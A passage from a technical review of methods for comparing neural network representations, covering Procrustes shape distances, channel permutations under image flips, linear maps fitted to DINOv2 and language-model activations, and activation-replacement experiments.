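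Researchers also have to decide whether to allow reflections. Classical shape analysis permits only rotations, but Williams and colleagues also allow reflections, which makes sense for neurons because swapping two neurons is a reflection. Suppose the transformed version of the running example were (0, 2), (0, −2), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the two neurons swapped. Then r is 1 if reflections are allowed, but with rotations only, the smallest singular value is subtracted instead of added, and r drops to (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the smallest singular value is usually negligible, so the choice hardly matters.

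### The shape distance

Williams and colleagues turn the similarity into an angle, θ = arccos r, which is zero when X and Y differ only by a shift, a uniform rescaling, a rotation or a reflection.

| Version | Σσᵢ | ‖X‖‖Y‖ | Similarity r | Angle θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0° |
| Stretched | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 36.9° |
| Flattened | 8 | 8.94 | 0.89 | 26.6° |

The angle θ satisfies the triangle inequality, unlike 1 − r, the more obvious way to turn r into a distance. So two versions that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. In the running example, r between the stretched and flattened versions is 0.447 and θ is 63.4°, exactly the sum of their angles to X. But 1 − r between them is 0.55, more than the sum of their distances from X, 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31.

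Violations of the triangle inequality also occur in real data. When Williams and colleagues used 1 − r, they found at least one violation for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of image networks. The inequality matters for studying one network under changed inputs when a researcher compares many versions of the inputs at once, for example to cluster transformations by their effect.

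"Procrustes distance" has more than one definition. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) uses the name for the smallest ‖XQ − Y‖, which changes if every activation in one set is doubled. In *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), uniform rescaling does not change the Procrustes distance. If both matrices are first scaled to unit norm, the smallest ‖XQ − Y‖ is √(2 − 2r), which makes it easy to convert between the two distances.

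### Why a lossy change can beat a lossless one

The flattened version scores higher than the stretched one, although only the flattening loses information.

This happens because r compares how variance is spread over directions, regardless of what that variance is useful for. In X, the first neuron has 8 of the 10 units of squared activation. Flattening removes the other 2 units, so the overall shape barely changes. Stretching multiplies those 2 units by 16, so the second neuron then has 32 of the 40 units. A milder stretch, by a factor of 2 instead of 4, would score 0.95, higher than the flattening.

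When information is lost, the score also depends on which neuron goes to zero. Here r is 0.89 with the second neuron at zero, but it would be 0.45 with the first at zero instead. In both cases, two of the four inputs become indistinguishable from each other.

A reverse fit doesn't help here, because aligning Y to X gives the same r as aligning X to Y. This symmetry is convenient for a distance, but it means that comparing forward and reverse maps can't show the loss the way it did in the previous section.

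### What the restriction buys and what it misses

An orthogonal matrix has D(D − 1)/2 free parameters instead of D². For 768 neurons that is 294,528 instead of 589,824, so the restriction only about halves the count. More importantly, an orthogonal map can't change any distance, so even with fewer inputs than neurons, it fits Y exactly only if all pairwise distances in Y match those in X.

This protection is weaker when there are few inputs. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other and have similar lengths, so two small, unrelated sets of them have almost the same shape and r approaches 1. Procrustes scores therefore also need a baseline from shuffled pairs.

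An orthogonal fit is easy to interpret if it is close and beats that baseline. The inverse of Q is Qᵀ, so if Q maps X to Y exactly, Qᵀ maps Y back to X without a second fit. The map also preserves nearest neighbours and clusters.

A poor fit is much harder to interpret, because the score can fall without any loss of information. Unequal scaling lowers it, as in the stretched version, and so does mixing features. If the second neuron of the running example became the sum of both neurons, subtracting the first neuron would recover the original, but r would be 0.95. A poor orthogonal fit is therefore not enough to conclude that the layer has lost information, and the next step is to try a less restricted map.

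Williams and colleagues define a family of comparisons between these extremes. They partly whiten each set of activations before aligning them, which shrinks the high-variance directions relative to the others. A parameter α controls the amount of whitening, from none at α = 1 (ordinary Procrustes alignment) to full at α = 0 (equivalent to CCA). The stretched version scores 0.80 at α = 1, 0.88 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 0. Comparisons with lower α are looser, but they need more inputs before their scores stabilize.

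For convolutional layers, they recommend giving each grid position its own row and fitting one small Q to the channels. If each row is instead a whole flattened grid, Q may mix positions freely, and the score can be the same whether or not a picture's positions are scrambled. Flattening also requires far more data. In one of their tests, the score was still rising after they had used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When they compared separately trained networks, the best spatial shift was usually close to zero, so they often skipped the search for it. If the inputs are flipped or shifted, though, the researcher has to reorder the grid before fitting Q.

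### Permutations

A permutation matrix has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it is orthogonal and only reorders neurons. To find the best one, the researcher picks one entry of XᵀY from each row and column so that the sum is as large as possible. Standard algorithms solve this linear assignment problem in time proportional to D³.

In the rotated version, the two possible sums are 0 + 0 and 8 − 2, so the best permutation gives a similarity of 6/10 = 0.6. The perfect map reverses the sign of one neuron, which no permutation can do.

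Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, give a reason to expect permutations in networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. If a transformation multiplies the values entering the ReLU by a matrix A and the values leaving it by a matrix B, then ReLU(xA) = ReLU(x)B must hold for every input x. When A and B are invertible, this is possible only if A = B and the matrix does nothing more than permute neurons and rescale each one by a positive factor.

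A short proof uses only three test inputs. Let aᵢ be row i of A, and let eᵢ be the input with a 1 for neuron i and zeros elsewhere.

1. The input −eᵢ gives ReLU(−aᵢ) = 0, so aᵢ has no negative entries.
2. The input eᵢ then gives ReLU(aᵢ) = aᵢ, which must equal row i of B. Hence A = B.
3. For any t > 0, the input eᵢ − teⱼ gives ReLU(aᵢ − taⱼ) = aᵢ. This fails wherever aᵢ and aⱼ are both positive, so no two rows can have nonzero entries in the same column.

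Since A is invertible, each of its D rows has at least one nonzero entry. Each of the D columns has at most one, so each row has exactly one.

The result narrows the search considerably for layers just before or after a ReLU, provided the layer is equivariant. It does not apply to activations that no ReLU acts on directly, such as the image embedding at the end of a vision transformer.

An equivariant network can also have layers that are not equivariant. Bökman and Kahl's simplest counterexample has one hidden neuron that depends only on the first of two inputs, followed by an output weight of zero. Swapping the inputs never changes the output, but the hidden neuron's new value cannot be computed from its old one. More realistically, every image might contain an important feature in both of its mirrored orientations. A network that detects only one orientation can then still be invariant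 on all the images it receives.

### Do trained networks permute their channels?

Bökman and Kahl tested horizontal flips on convolutional networks. They copied a trained network, flipped all the copy's filters, and reordered its channels, using activations to match each one with a channel of the original. They then averaged the weights of the two networks. If flipping an image only permutes channels, the averaged network should work as well as the original. They call the relative fall in accuracy the barrier.

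The table gives their results for VGG11 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The invariance error is the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, divided by the average size of the two outputs.

| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flipped images | 0.879 | 0.410 | 0.050 |
| Flipped images included | 0.901 | 0.282 | 0.040 |
| Flipped images and a penalty on the difference in output | 0.892 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
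| Architecture built to be flip-equivariant | 0.899 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The network trained with the penalty came almost as close to permuting its channels as the one built to do so. Even without flipped images, the barrier was only 5%, probably because photographs as a collection are nearly mirror-symmetric. The barrier of 0.001 in the last row should be zero, but Bökman and Kahl report that their matching method sometimes paired the wrong channels.

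On the larger ImageNet photographs, averaging a ResNet-50 with its flipped copy reduced accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe. Earlier work had found a drop of 20 points when averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s. Four networks trained without labels had higher relative barriers (0.08 to 0.17) than the supervised ones (0.04 and 0.05), although three of the four had lower invariance errors. At least for these networks, an output that barely changes under flips was not good evidence that flips permute the channels. Imperfect matching may partly explain the higher barriers.

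In the same experiment, flipping every filter in one ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%, even before any averaging. This happened because layers that skip every second position start at the left edge and don't reach the right edge when the image width is even, so a mirrored image is sampled at slightly different positions.

### When equivariance must hold layer by layer

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* proves that, under certain conditions, a network that is equivariant from input to output must also be equivariant at every layer.

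The idea of the proof is easiest to follow for a network whose output stays the same when the input image is mirrored. Mirroring only the first layer's weights gives a new network whose output for each image is the original network's output for the mirror image, so the two networks compute the same function. Suppose that two sets of weights that compute the same function can differ only by a reordering of hidden neurons that the next layer undoes. Then some reordering turns the mirrored first layer into the original one. Mirroring the input therefore reorders the first layer's activations, and the same reasoning applies to the later layers. If the reordering for each transformation is unique, the reordering for two transformations in a row is the product of their separate reorderings.

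The theorem's main condition is the assumption about weights, called identifiability. It allows for any symmetry that the activation function permits, so tanh neurons may also change sign. The theorem needs only a weak form, in which identifiability may hold for a smaller network with inactive and duplicate neurons removed. The theorem also requires that the weights of the first and last layers can absorb the transformation, and that the network is exactly equivariant on all inputs.

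Mathematicians have proved identifiability for fully connected networks with tanh and some other activation functions. It is an open problem for deep ReLU networks and ordinary softmax attention. The theorem also does not cover skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. Most current vision and language models therefore fall outside the proven cases.

One obstacle is the identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Two neurons with opposite weights can together pass a value through the ReLU unchanged. A layer made of such pairs can therefore respond to a transformation without permuting its neurons. GELU, an activation function common in transformers, satisfies the same identity.

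Small networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a mirroring penalty illustrate both situations. With tanh, the first-layer filters were symmetric, antisymmetric, or paired with a mirrored copy that was sometimes negated, so mirroring the image permuted neurons and changed some signs. With GELU, many filters in a network trained to reproduce its input had a negated copy, the pattern that bypasses the nonlinearity. In a network with eight attention heads, two heads swapped roles when the image was mirrored.

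A neuron that later layers never use can respond to mirroring in any way without affecting the output. The theorem deals with this by allowing an equivalent network in which that neuron is zero. Recorded activations come from the original network, so unused neurons can lower the score of a permutation or Procrustes fit even if the network is otherwise equivariant.

### Linear and orthogonal maps on DINOv2

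Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, compared an unrestricted linear regression with a Procrustes map without a scale factor, fitting both to the same activations. The activations were the 768 numbers in the summary token of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, for rendered images of scanned objects such as a toy rabbit. For each transformation they made 3,000 image pairs, each showing the object at a random position or in a random 3D orientation and then after a fixed shift or rotation. They scored the regression on held-out pairs.

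The last column below is a calculation from their figures, explained after the table.

| Transformation | Linear R² | Procrustes R² | Procrustes R² with best scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift right, 10 pixels | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Shift right, 30 pixels | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Shift right, 50 pixels | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Diagonal shift, 30 pixels | 0.71 | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Rotation in the image plane, 30° | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
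| Rotation in the image plane, 90° | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Rotation about the vertical axis (Y), 30° | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.24 |
| Rotation about the vertical axis (Y), 90° | 0.27 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| Rotation about the horizontal axis (X), 30° | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Rotation about the horizontal axis (X), 90° | 0.35 | −0.04 | 0.23 |

A negative Procrustes score is evidence only against an orthogonal map, though Lyu and colleagues describe it as "strong evidence against the existence of a linear operator". A linear regression can always predict the mean of Y by setting W to zero. An orthogonal map can't, because its predictions have to vary as much as X does. If they point in the wrong directions, they fit Y worse than the mean would.

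When X and Y have the same total variance, the Procrustes R² equals 2r − 1, where r is the inner product of XQ and Y divided by ‖X‖‖Y‖, so it is negative when r is below one half. Allowing the predictions to shrink by a common factor raises the score to r², which is never negative. Equal variance is a safe assumption for 3D rotations, since rotating a uniformly random orientation gives another uniformly random orientation, and it should hold roughly for shifts.

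After the correction, a rotation of activation space plus uniform shrinking explains 0.43 of the variance for the 30° rotation in the image plane, almost as much as the best linear map. For the diagonal shift, the orthogonal map explains less than half of the variance that the best linear map does, so the shift must stretch or mix the activations considerably. For rotations that bring hidden sides of the object into view, no linear map explains more than about a third of the variance.

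### Composing maps

Equivariance should also hold when one transformation follows another. If W_g predicts the effect of g and W_h that of h, then g followed by h should have the effect W_gW_h, so that

φ(h(g(x))) ≈ φ(x)W_gW_h.

To test this, a researcher can fit a map directly to pairs that differ by both transformations and compare its held-out predictions with those of the product. Comparing the matrices entry by entry is less reliable, because some coefficients are poorly determined. If the transformations do not commute, as with rotations about different axes, both orders are worth testing, because two maps that give the same product in either order can't be describing those rotations correctly, even if each fits well separately.

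In the running example, applying the 90° map twice reverses the sign of every activation, as a 180° turn should, and applying it four times leaves every activation unchanged.

However, small fitting errors grow quickly when a map is applied repeatedly. The ridge map from the previous section, with λ = 2, has an R² of 0.92 for one turn. Applying it twice multiplies every activation by −0.4 instead of −1, and R² falls to 0.64. After four turns, the activations have shrunk to 0.16 of their size and R² is 0.29. The layer in this example is perfectly equivariant, so the whole decline comes from the regulariser. A composition test should therefore always report how well each map fits in a single step.

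Lyu and colleagues applied the test to random walks of up to 20 steps. Each walk consisted of 20-pixel shifts, of shifts mixed with rotations in the image plane, or of 30° rotations about three axes in space. For each of the six possible moves, they fitted one linear map (which they call a probe) on single steps, then applied the maps in sequence. The table gives the share of variance left unexplained, 1 − R², where 1 means the maps predict no better than the mean.

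| Network and moves | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, shifts | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| DINOv2, shifts and in-plane rotations | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| DINOv2, 3D rotations | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50, shifts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, shifts and in-plane rotations | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50, 3D rotations | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The maps for shifts compose well, but those for 3D rotations do not. Larger networks barely helped. The 20-step figure for 3D rotations fell from 0.75 with the smallest DINOv2 to 0.71 with one that has over ten times as many parameters.

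Most of the gap is already present after 5 steps. For DINOv2, 3D rotations leave 0.51 more variance unexplained than shifts after 5 steps and 0.55 more after 20. In the single-step experiment above, linear regression left about two thirds of the variance unexplained for rotations about the X and Y axes. So the gap seems to come mainly from poor individual maps rather than from good maps failing to combine.

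### How far the complexity argument explains the results

Lyu and colleagues argue that these networks fail on 3D rotations for a mathematical reason. Shifts commute, so a network can add them up in any order, but 3D rotations do not. They include the 60 rotations of an icosahedron, which form a non-solvable group called A₅. Non-solvable means, roughly, that the group cannot be built up from a finite series of commuting stages.

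The word problem for A₅ is to decide whether a long list of rotations from the group cancels out. Barrington proved that it is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision belongs to TC⁰, whose circuits have fixed depth. If TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, such a transformer can't solve the word problem for lists of every length. Lyu and colleagues conclude that it can't have embeddings on which all 3D rotations act linearly, because those embeddings would contain the answer to the word problem.

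Lyu and colleagues assume without proof that the two classes are strictly separated, a widely believed conjecture. Such conjectures can turn out to be wrong. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a different assumption that many hardness results had relied on.

A more serious difficulty is that, even if the conjecture is true, the encoder does not have to solve the word problem. That problem is hard because the solver receives a long list of moves, whereas the encoder receives only the final picture, after the rendering software has multiplied the rotations. Suppose an object appears only in the 60 orientations of A₅ and looks different in each. A network could recognise each picture and switch on a different one of 60 output neurons. Every rotation would then permute those neurons,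 so the embedding would be exactly equivariant and its maps would compose perfectly. The depth the network needed would not depend on how many moves had produced the picture.

Non-solvability also can't explain the poor single-step fits. Rotations about a single axis commute, yet a linear map explained only 0.32 of the variance for a 30° turn about the vertical axis. A simpler explanation is that the turn brings hidden surfaces into view. Testing the composed maps on a random walk of rotations about the vertical axis alone would help decide between these explanations, because such rotations commute but still reveal new sides of the object. If the maps failed as badly on that walk as on the full 3D one, non-solvability would not be the cause.

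## How flexible the map must be

Fitting only one kind of map shows whether that kind is good enough. Fitting increasingly flexible maps to the same pairs also shows what the simpler maps missed. Cheng and Kriegeskorte used this method to study how an instruction changes a model's activations for the accompanying text or picture, and Krey and colleagues compared such maps on edited images.

### Five nested classes of maps

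Cheng and Kriegeskorte use five classes of maps, and each class in principle contains all the simpler ones. In the table, μ_X and μ_Y are the column means of X and Y, and X̃ and Ỹ are the centred matrices.

| Class | Map | Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | b = μ_Y − μ_X |
| Rotation or reflection with uniform scaling | μ_Y + c(x − μ_X)Q | Procrustes solution for Q, with the best scale factor c |
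| Axis-wise scaling | μ_Y + (x − μ_X)QD | Same Q, then least squares for each neuron's scale factor |
| Affine | μ_Y + (x − μ_X)M | Ridge regression: M = (X̃ᵀX̃ + λI)⁻¹X̃ᵀỸ, with λ = 1 |
| Nonlinear | μ_Y + g(x − μ_X) | Gradient descent on a small network g |

D is a diagonal matrix that gives each neuron its own scale factor after the rotation. If z is column j of X̃Q and y is column j of Ỹ, the factor for neuron j is z·y / ‖z‖². This procedure keeps Q from the previous class rather than optimizing Q and D together, so it can miss the best map in its class. Any improvement in fit it misses is then counted as a gain from moving to the affine class.

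The score for class k, R²ₖ, is held-out R² with the unchanged activations as the baseline. Each class contributes R²ₖ − R²ₖ₋₁, except translation, which contributes its whole R². The five contributions and the share that the nonlinear map leaves unexplained add up to 1.

To show how to read the increments, the table extends the running example with a rotated version whose activations are all shifted by (10, 10) and a version whose second neuron is the sum of the original two. The maps are fitted without a ridge penalty and scored on the four inputs used to fit them. The nonlinear class would not raise any of these scores.

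| Version | Translation | Rotation and uniform scaling | Axis-wise scaling | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated and shifted | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Stretched | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Flattened | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Second neuron is the sum | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A large shift can hide other changes. In the second row, the activations have rotated by 90°, but translation accounts for 98% of the change because the shift is much larger than the distances between inputs.

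The stretched and flattened versions have identical increments, although only flattening loses information. Axis-wise scaling can multiply an axis by 0 or by 4, so the method describes the change but doesn't show whether it can be undone.

In the last row, only the affine class can exactly reproduce the mixing of the two neurons. Its increment is just 0.15 because a rotation, which comes earlier in the series, already reproduces most of the change. In their guide to interpreting the increments, Cheng and Kriegeskorte list a general linear map as a case where the affine increment approaches 1. That is too optimistic, since the increment can be small even when there is a good deal of mixing.

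### Why an increment can be negative

A more flexible class of maps fits the training inputs at least as well as a simpler one, provided both estimators find the best map in their class. It can still do worse on held-out inputs, because the more flexible map may have fit chance patterns in the training inputs.

Suppose the transformation only adds 2 to the first neuron, and the researcher fits on inputs 1 and 2 and tests on inputs 3 and 4. Translation predicts the test inputs perfectly, so its R² is 1. The second neuron never varied during fitting, so the smallest affine map that fits the training inputs sets it to zero. This map is off by 1 on each test input, while leaving the activation unchanged is off by 2. The squared errors sum to 2 and 8, so the affine map's R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and its increment over translation is −0.25.

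The same problem can arise in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments. Their models' activations have 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, but each fit used only 800 to 1,536 texts or pictures. Ridge regression maps any direction absent from the training data to zero, whereas a translation or rotation keeps its length. A small affine increment may therefore reflect too few inputs to estimate the mixing.

Activations tend to grow with depth. Yang (2026, *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps*) measured an average activation length of 12 at layer 4 and 159 at layer 28 of the language model Qwen3-4B. Keeping the penalty λ at 1 in every layer therefore shrinks the map more in early layers, where activations are smaller, and could make affine maps look less useful there than they are.

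The nonlinear class also does not contain the affine one. The network g has a single hidden layer of 512 units, so its outputs can vary along at most 512 directions, while an affine map can use thousands. Cheng and Kriegeskorte call the nonlinear increment a lower bound on what an arbitrarily flexible map could explain. An increment near zero could also result from a real nonlinear gain offset by a loss from this bottleneck.

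### How instructions change activations

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested three language models on texts (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three vision-language models on pictures (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). In each dataset, an instruction can ask about either of two attributes.

| Dataset | Number of inputs | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| EmotionalStory | 1,920 short stories | Topic, emotion |
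| WritingStyle | 1,440 short passages | Topic, style |
| Number | 1,247 short texts | Numbers mentioned, numerical task |
| EmoSet | 1,600 pictures | Content, emotion |
| StyleTransfer | 1,920 pictures | Scene, artistic style |
| COCO | 1,000 photographs | Presence of people, number of people |

There were six kinds of instruction pairs. Some changed the attribute, for example from "What topic is this text about?" to "What emotion does this text express?" Others kept the attribute but changed the question, either from open to yes/no or from asking about joy to asking about sadness. In the rest, the original instruction was irrelevant, such as "What is the capital of France?" The maps were fitted at every layer with five-fold cross-validation, so each score was measured on texts or pictures not used to fit the map.

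The instruction changed the activations little in early layers, where the squared change was between 0.01% and 1% of their squared length, compared with between 10% and 100% in the top layers. Each R² is a share of this change, so a high R² in an early layer may reflect a very small effect.

Translation added the most overall and dominated in early layers. The more flexible classes of map added less, mostly from the middle layers onwards and especially in the final ones. Averaged over layers, affine maps came second and rotation with uniform scaling third, while axis-wise scaling and nonlinear maps added the least. The order was the same for all six kinds of instruction pair, though rotation and affine maps added more when both instructions were yes/no questions.

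OPT-2.7B relied less on translation in early layers than Llama-3 and Qwen3 did. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that Llama-3 and Qwen3 may encode the instruction in fewer dimensions. But OPT is also the only one of the three not trained to follow instructions, and its questions were in a different format, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

To check whether the maps depend on the exact wording, they also fitted maps to three paraphrases of the second instruction and tested them on activations for the original wording. For Llama-3 and the emotion question, these maps did almost as well as maps fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. For LLaVA-OneVision and the artistic style question, they did so only in deeper layers.

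Maps transferred less well between datasets. When Llama-3's maps were fitted on EmotionalStory and applied to WritingStyle, translation explained much less in deep layers than it did within one dataset. Transfer from WritingStyle to EmotionalStory worked better. So even the average shift caused by an instruction depends partly on the texts.

### Most of the variance, none of the task geometry

An instruction to name the emotion should bring stories with the same emotion closer together in activation space. Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured this by correlating the distances between activations with the distances expected from the labels, and by computing a silhouette score, which is high when inputs with the same label form compact, well-separated clusters. In the top layers, both measures were clearly higher when the instruction asked about the labeled attribute.

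Axis-wise scaling moved the original activations partway towards this arrangement. Affine maps were the first to come close to it, and the further gain from nonlinear maps was smaller than the gain from axis-wise scaling to affine maps.

This may seem to contradict the success of translation, but a translation can't change the distance between two inputs:

‖(xᵢ + b) − (xⱼ + b)‖ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

A rotation doesn't change distances either, and uniform scaling multiplies them all by the same factor, so neither affects the ranking of distances or the silhouette score. The first two classes would therefore have left the task geometry unchanged even if they had explained 99% of the variance. Translation captures the change that all inputs share, but the grouping by emotion depends on how inputs change relative to each other.

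Estimating b doesn't require paired activations, because shuffling the rows of Y doesn't change its mean. A large translation increment is therefore good evidence that the instruction has a common effect, but it doesn't show what happens to individual stories.

The affine result is more informative because, on a held-out story, the map receives only the activation recorded under the topic question. If the map's output groups stories by emotion, that activation must already have contained information about the emotion, probably in low-variance directions that the map amplifies.

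### Putting the mapped activation back into the network

R² measures how close the map's prediction is to the actual activation, but the part the map misses may be what later layers need. To test this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran a model on a held-out input with the original instruction, replaced the final prompt token's activation at one layer with the map's output, and let the model continue. They used keywords to check whether the answer addressed the new question and whether it was correct.

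Translation alone often changed the answer in the right direction. Each more flexible class of map brought the results closer to those for the new instruction, and the affine maps improved both task geometry and behaviour.

The sample outputs make the differences easier to see. In one set, the original question was whether a picture contained people, and the new question was how many people it contained. The table counts how often each map produced the same number as inserting the actual activation for the new question.

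| Model | Pictures | Translation | Rotation and uniform scaling | Axis-wise scaling | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

With a translated activation, Qwen3-VL still gave answers such as "yes, there are people in this image", without a number. These examples are only illustrative, since twelve pictures are far too few to compare the classes reliably.

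Translation adds the same vector for every picture, so it is surprising that it could produce correct counts. The activation for the yes/no question may already have contained the count, in which case the shift only made the model report it. Alternatively, the shift may have caused later layers to retrieve the count from the picture's tokens, which remain available throughout the run.

The outputs for irrelevant questions favour the first explanation. When the original question was about the capital of France, a translated activation led LLaVA-OneVision to answer "two" for picture after picture, so the shift did not seem to trigger a lookup. With rotation and uniform scaling, five of the seven answers matched the reference. A stronger test would insert a mapped activation from one picture into a run on another and check which picture's count the model gives.

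The reference in these tests is the actual activation for the new instruction, inserted at the same layer and token. It is a fairer standard than a normal run with the new instruction, because the rest of the run, including the activations of all earlier tokens, still comes from the original instruction. Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe the reference as an upper bound on what any fitted replacement can recover, but it isn't strictly one, because a map that removes accidental variation from an activation could lead to more correct answers than the real activation does.

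Later layers may also accept an activation that the network would never produce by itself. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) used trained maps to connect layers of separate small image networks. The combined network could reach high accuracy even when the map fed a late layer's activations into a much earlier position in the other network. They suspected that the maps produced different activations that happened to give similar results. Cheng and Kriegeskorte reduced this risk by fitting their maps to activations, as Balogh and Jelasity recommend, rather than to correct answers. Some risk remains because a predicted activation can still be far from any real one.

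Even if the map is accurate, replacing one token's representation at one layer may have no effect because the model has stored the relevant information elsewhere, so a failed replacement does not establish that the map is inaccurate.

### When a shift is not enough

Translation does much worse on some changes to a text. Yang gave Qwen3-4B descriptions of containers that were empty or held one of four colours, then added an action that emptied a container or filled it with a colour. For each action, he fitted maps from the final token's activation before the action to the final token's activation after it, and tested them on containers not used for fitting.

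His error measure is the distance between the predicted and true activations, divided by the distance the activation moved, so predicting no change gives an error of 1. At layer 28 of 36, translation had an error of 0.917 and the affine maps averaged 0.519.

Translation probably did so badly because of how the actions work. Filling a container with red makes it red whatever it held before. If colours correspond to positions in activation space, green and blue must move in different directions to reach red, so no single translation can move both there. An affine map can delete the old colour and add the new one.

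Yang also replaced activations with ones for a different state and measured the effect on the model's answer. The table gives the change in the difference between two answers' logits (the scores the model converts into probabilities), minus the change caused by a control replacement.

| Layer | Error of the affine maps | Effect of replacing the activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.0003 |
| 16 | 0.347 | 0.002 |
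| 28 | 0.519 | 2.33 |
| 36 | 0.549 | 4.41 |

The maps fitted best in layers where replacing the activation had no detectable effect. Activations in the two earlier layers varied along little more than one direction, which makes them easier to predict. A good fit therefore isn't a reason to choose a layer for an intervention, and averaging R² over layers mixes layers that affect the answer with layers that apparently don't.

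The fitting data also affected the error here. Each map was fitted on 500 training pairs, with 2,560 numbers per activation. Adding the 100 validation pairs, which described another container, reduced the error at layer 28 from 0.519 to 0.474. The extra data helped much less when two maps were applied one after the other to predict the effect of two actions in a row. That error fell only from 0.811 to 0.798, compared with 0.443 for a single map fitted directly to both actions.

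### One linear map for every position in an image

Krey and colleagues varied the map's flexibility in two ways, by allowing nonlinear maps and by letting a prediction depend on other parts of the image. They used images of cars, birds and bedrooms, and compared layers in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and two vision transformers, SwinV2 and DINOv3. ConvNeXt and SwinV2 were trained on labelled images, and DINOv3 was trained without labels.

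- The linear map applies the same matrix and offset at every position in the grid.
- The MLP is also the same at every position, but has a hidden layer and is nonlinear.
- The CNN can use neighbouring positions.
- The transformer can use the whole image.

For rotations and mirroring, all of these maps were applied after the reordering of positions described earlier. Horizontal mirroring needed little more than this reordering, similar to AlexNet, where it needed no correction.

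Sharing one matrix across positions provides far more data to fit it than Cheng and Kriegeskorte had. ConvNeXt's deepest grid has 9 × 9 positions with 1,024 channels each, so each image supplies 81 rows of data, although rows from the same image are not independent.

Krey and colleagues judged the results by turning predicted activations back into images and comparing these with the edited originals. The linear map was often nearly as good as the others. It could turn a car blue or switch on a bedroom lamp, even though it was given no information about where the car or lamp was. The activation at each position evidently contains enough information about what is there for the map to make the edit in the right place. Switching on headlights worked only from the middle stage onwards.

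The table gives the average squared pixel error for ConvNeXt on car images, with the linear map's error first and the transformer's second.

| Edit | Early stage | Middle stage | Deepest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changes and noise | 285 / 240 | 442 / 419 | 714 / 1,024 |
| Coloured rectangles | 1,516 / 1,091 | 1,247 / 583 | 1,200 / 1,002 |
| Semantic edits | 2,045 / 974 | 2,125 / 1,172 | 1,700 / 2,395 |
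| Rotation and mirroring | 182 / 103 | 723 / 620 | 1,099 / 1,434 |

At the deepest stage, the linear map had a lower pixel error than the transformer in three of the four rows, and in 19 of 24 comparisons across the three networks and the car and bedroom images. This contradicts the main text, which reports that the transformer gave the best results on every metric at every stage.

Coloured rectangles are hard for the linear map because the rectangle always covers the same part of the image, but the map is the same at every position. It can therefore add the rectangle only if the activations encode their position. Added objects, such as a teddy bear on a bed or police lights on a car, were also difficult. In ConvNeXt and SwinV2, they could be mapped reliably only at the deepest stage, and the CNN and transformer often did better than the local maps. Part of the error is unavoidable, because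 the original picture does not determine every detail of the teddy bear that the image editor adds.

Results for DINOv3 were less consistent, and markedly worse at the middle stage. For colour changes and noise in car images, the linear map's pixel error at that stage was 4,376 and the transformer's was 4,414, so the failure can't be due to linearity. Either DINOv3's activations are harder to predict with all these maps, or the method for turning them back into images works less well.

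Krey and colleagues conclude that linear maps generally become more adequate with depth in ConvNeXt and SwinV2. The design of the three other, supposedly more flexible maps weakens this conclusion. They all have an internal width of 512, while ConvNeXt and SwinV2 have 256 channels at the early stage, 512 at the middle stage and 1,024 at the deepest, so these maps have to compress the activations only at the deepest stage. This bottleneck may have little effect, since limiting the linear map to 512 directions hardly changed the images, but the comparison would be cleaner without it.

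### What the fitted matrix does

An offset alone failed for several kinds of image edit, unlike in the experiments with instructions. This makes sense for local edits, because the same offset would have to turn a car blue and leave the road grey. Orthogonal maps worked on some images but failed completely on others with the same edit. Ridge regression was about as good as the trained linear map. Fitting a separate matrix at each position made the images worse, and neighbouring positions were visibly misaligned.

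The linear map's offset was negligible compared with the rest of its output, but this isn't evidence against a constant shift, because Krey and colleagues did not centre the activations. If μ is the mean activation, xW = (x − μ)W + μW, and μW can include a shift common to all inputs. The failure of the offset-only map is better evidence against a constant shift.

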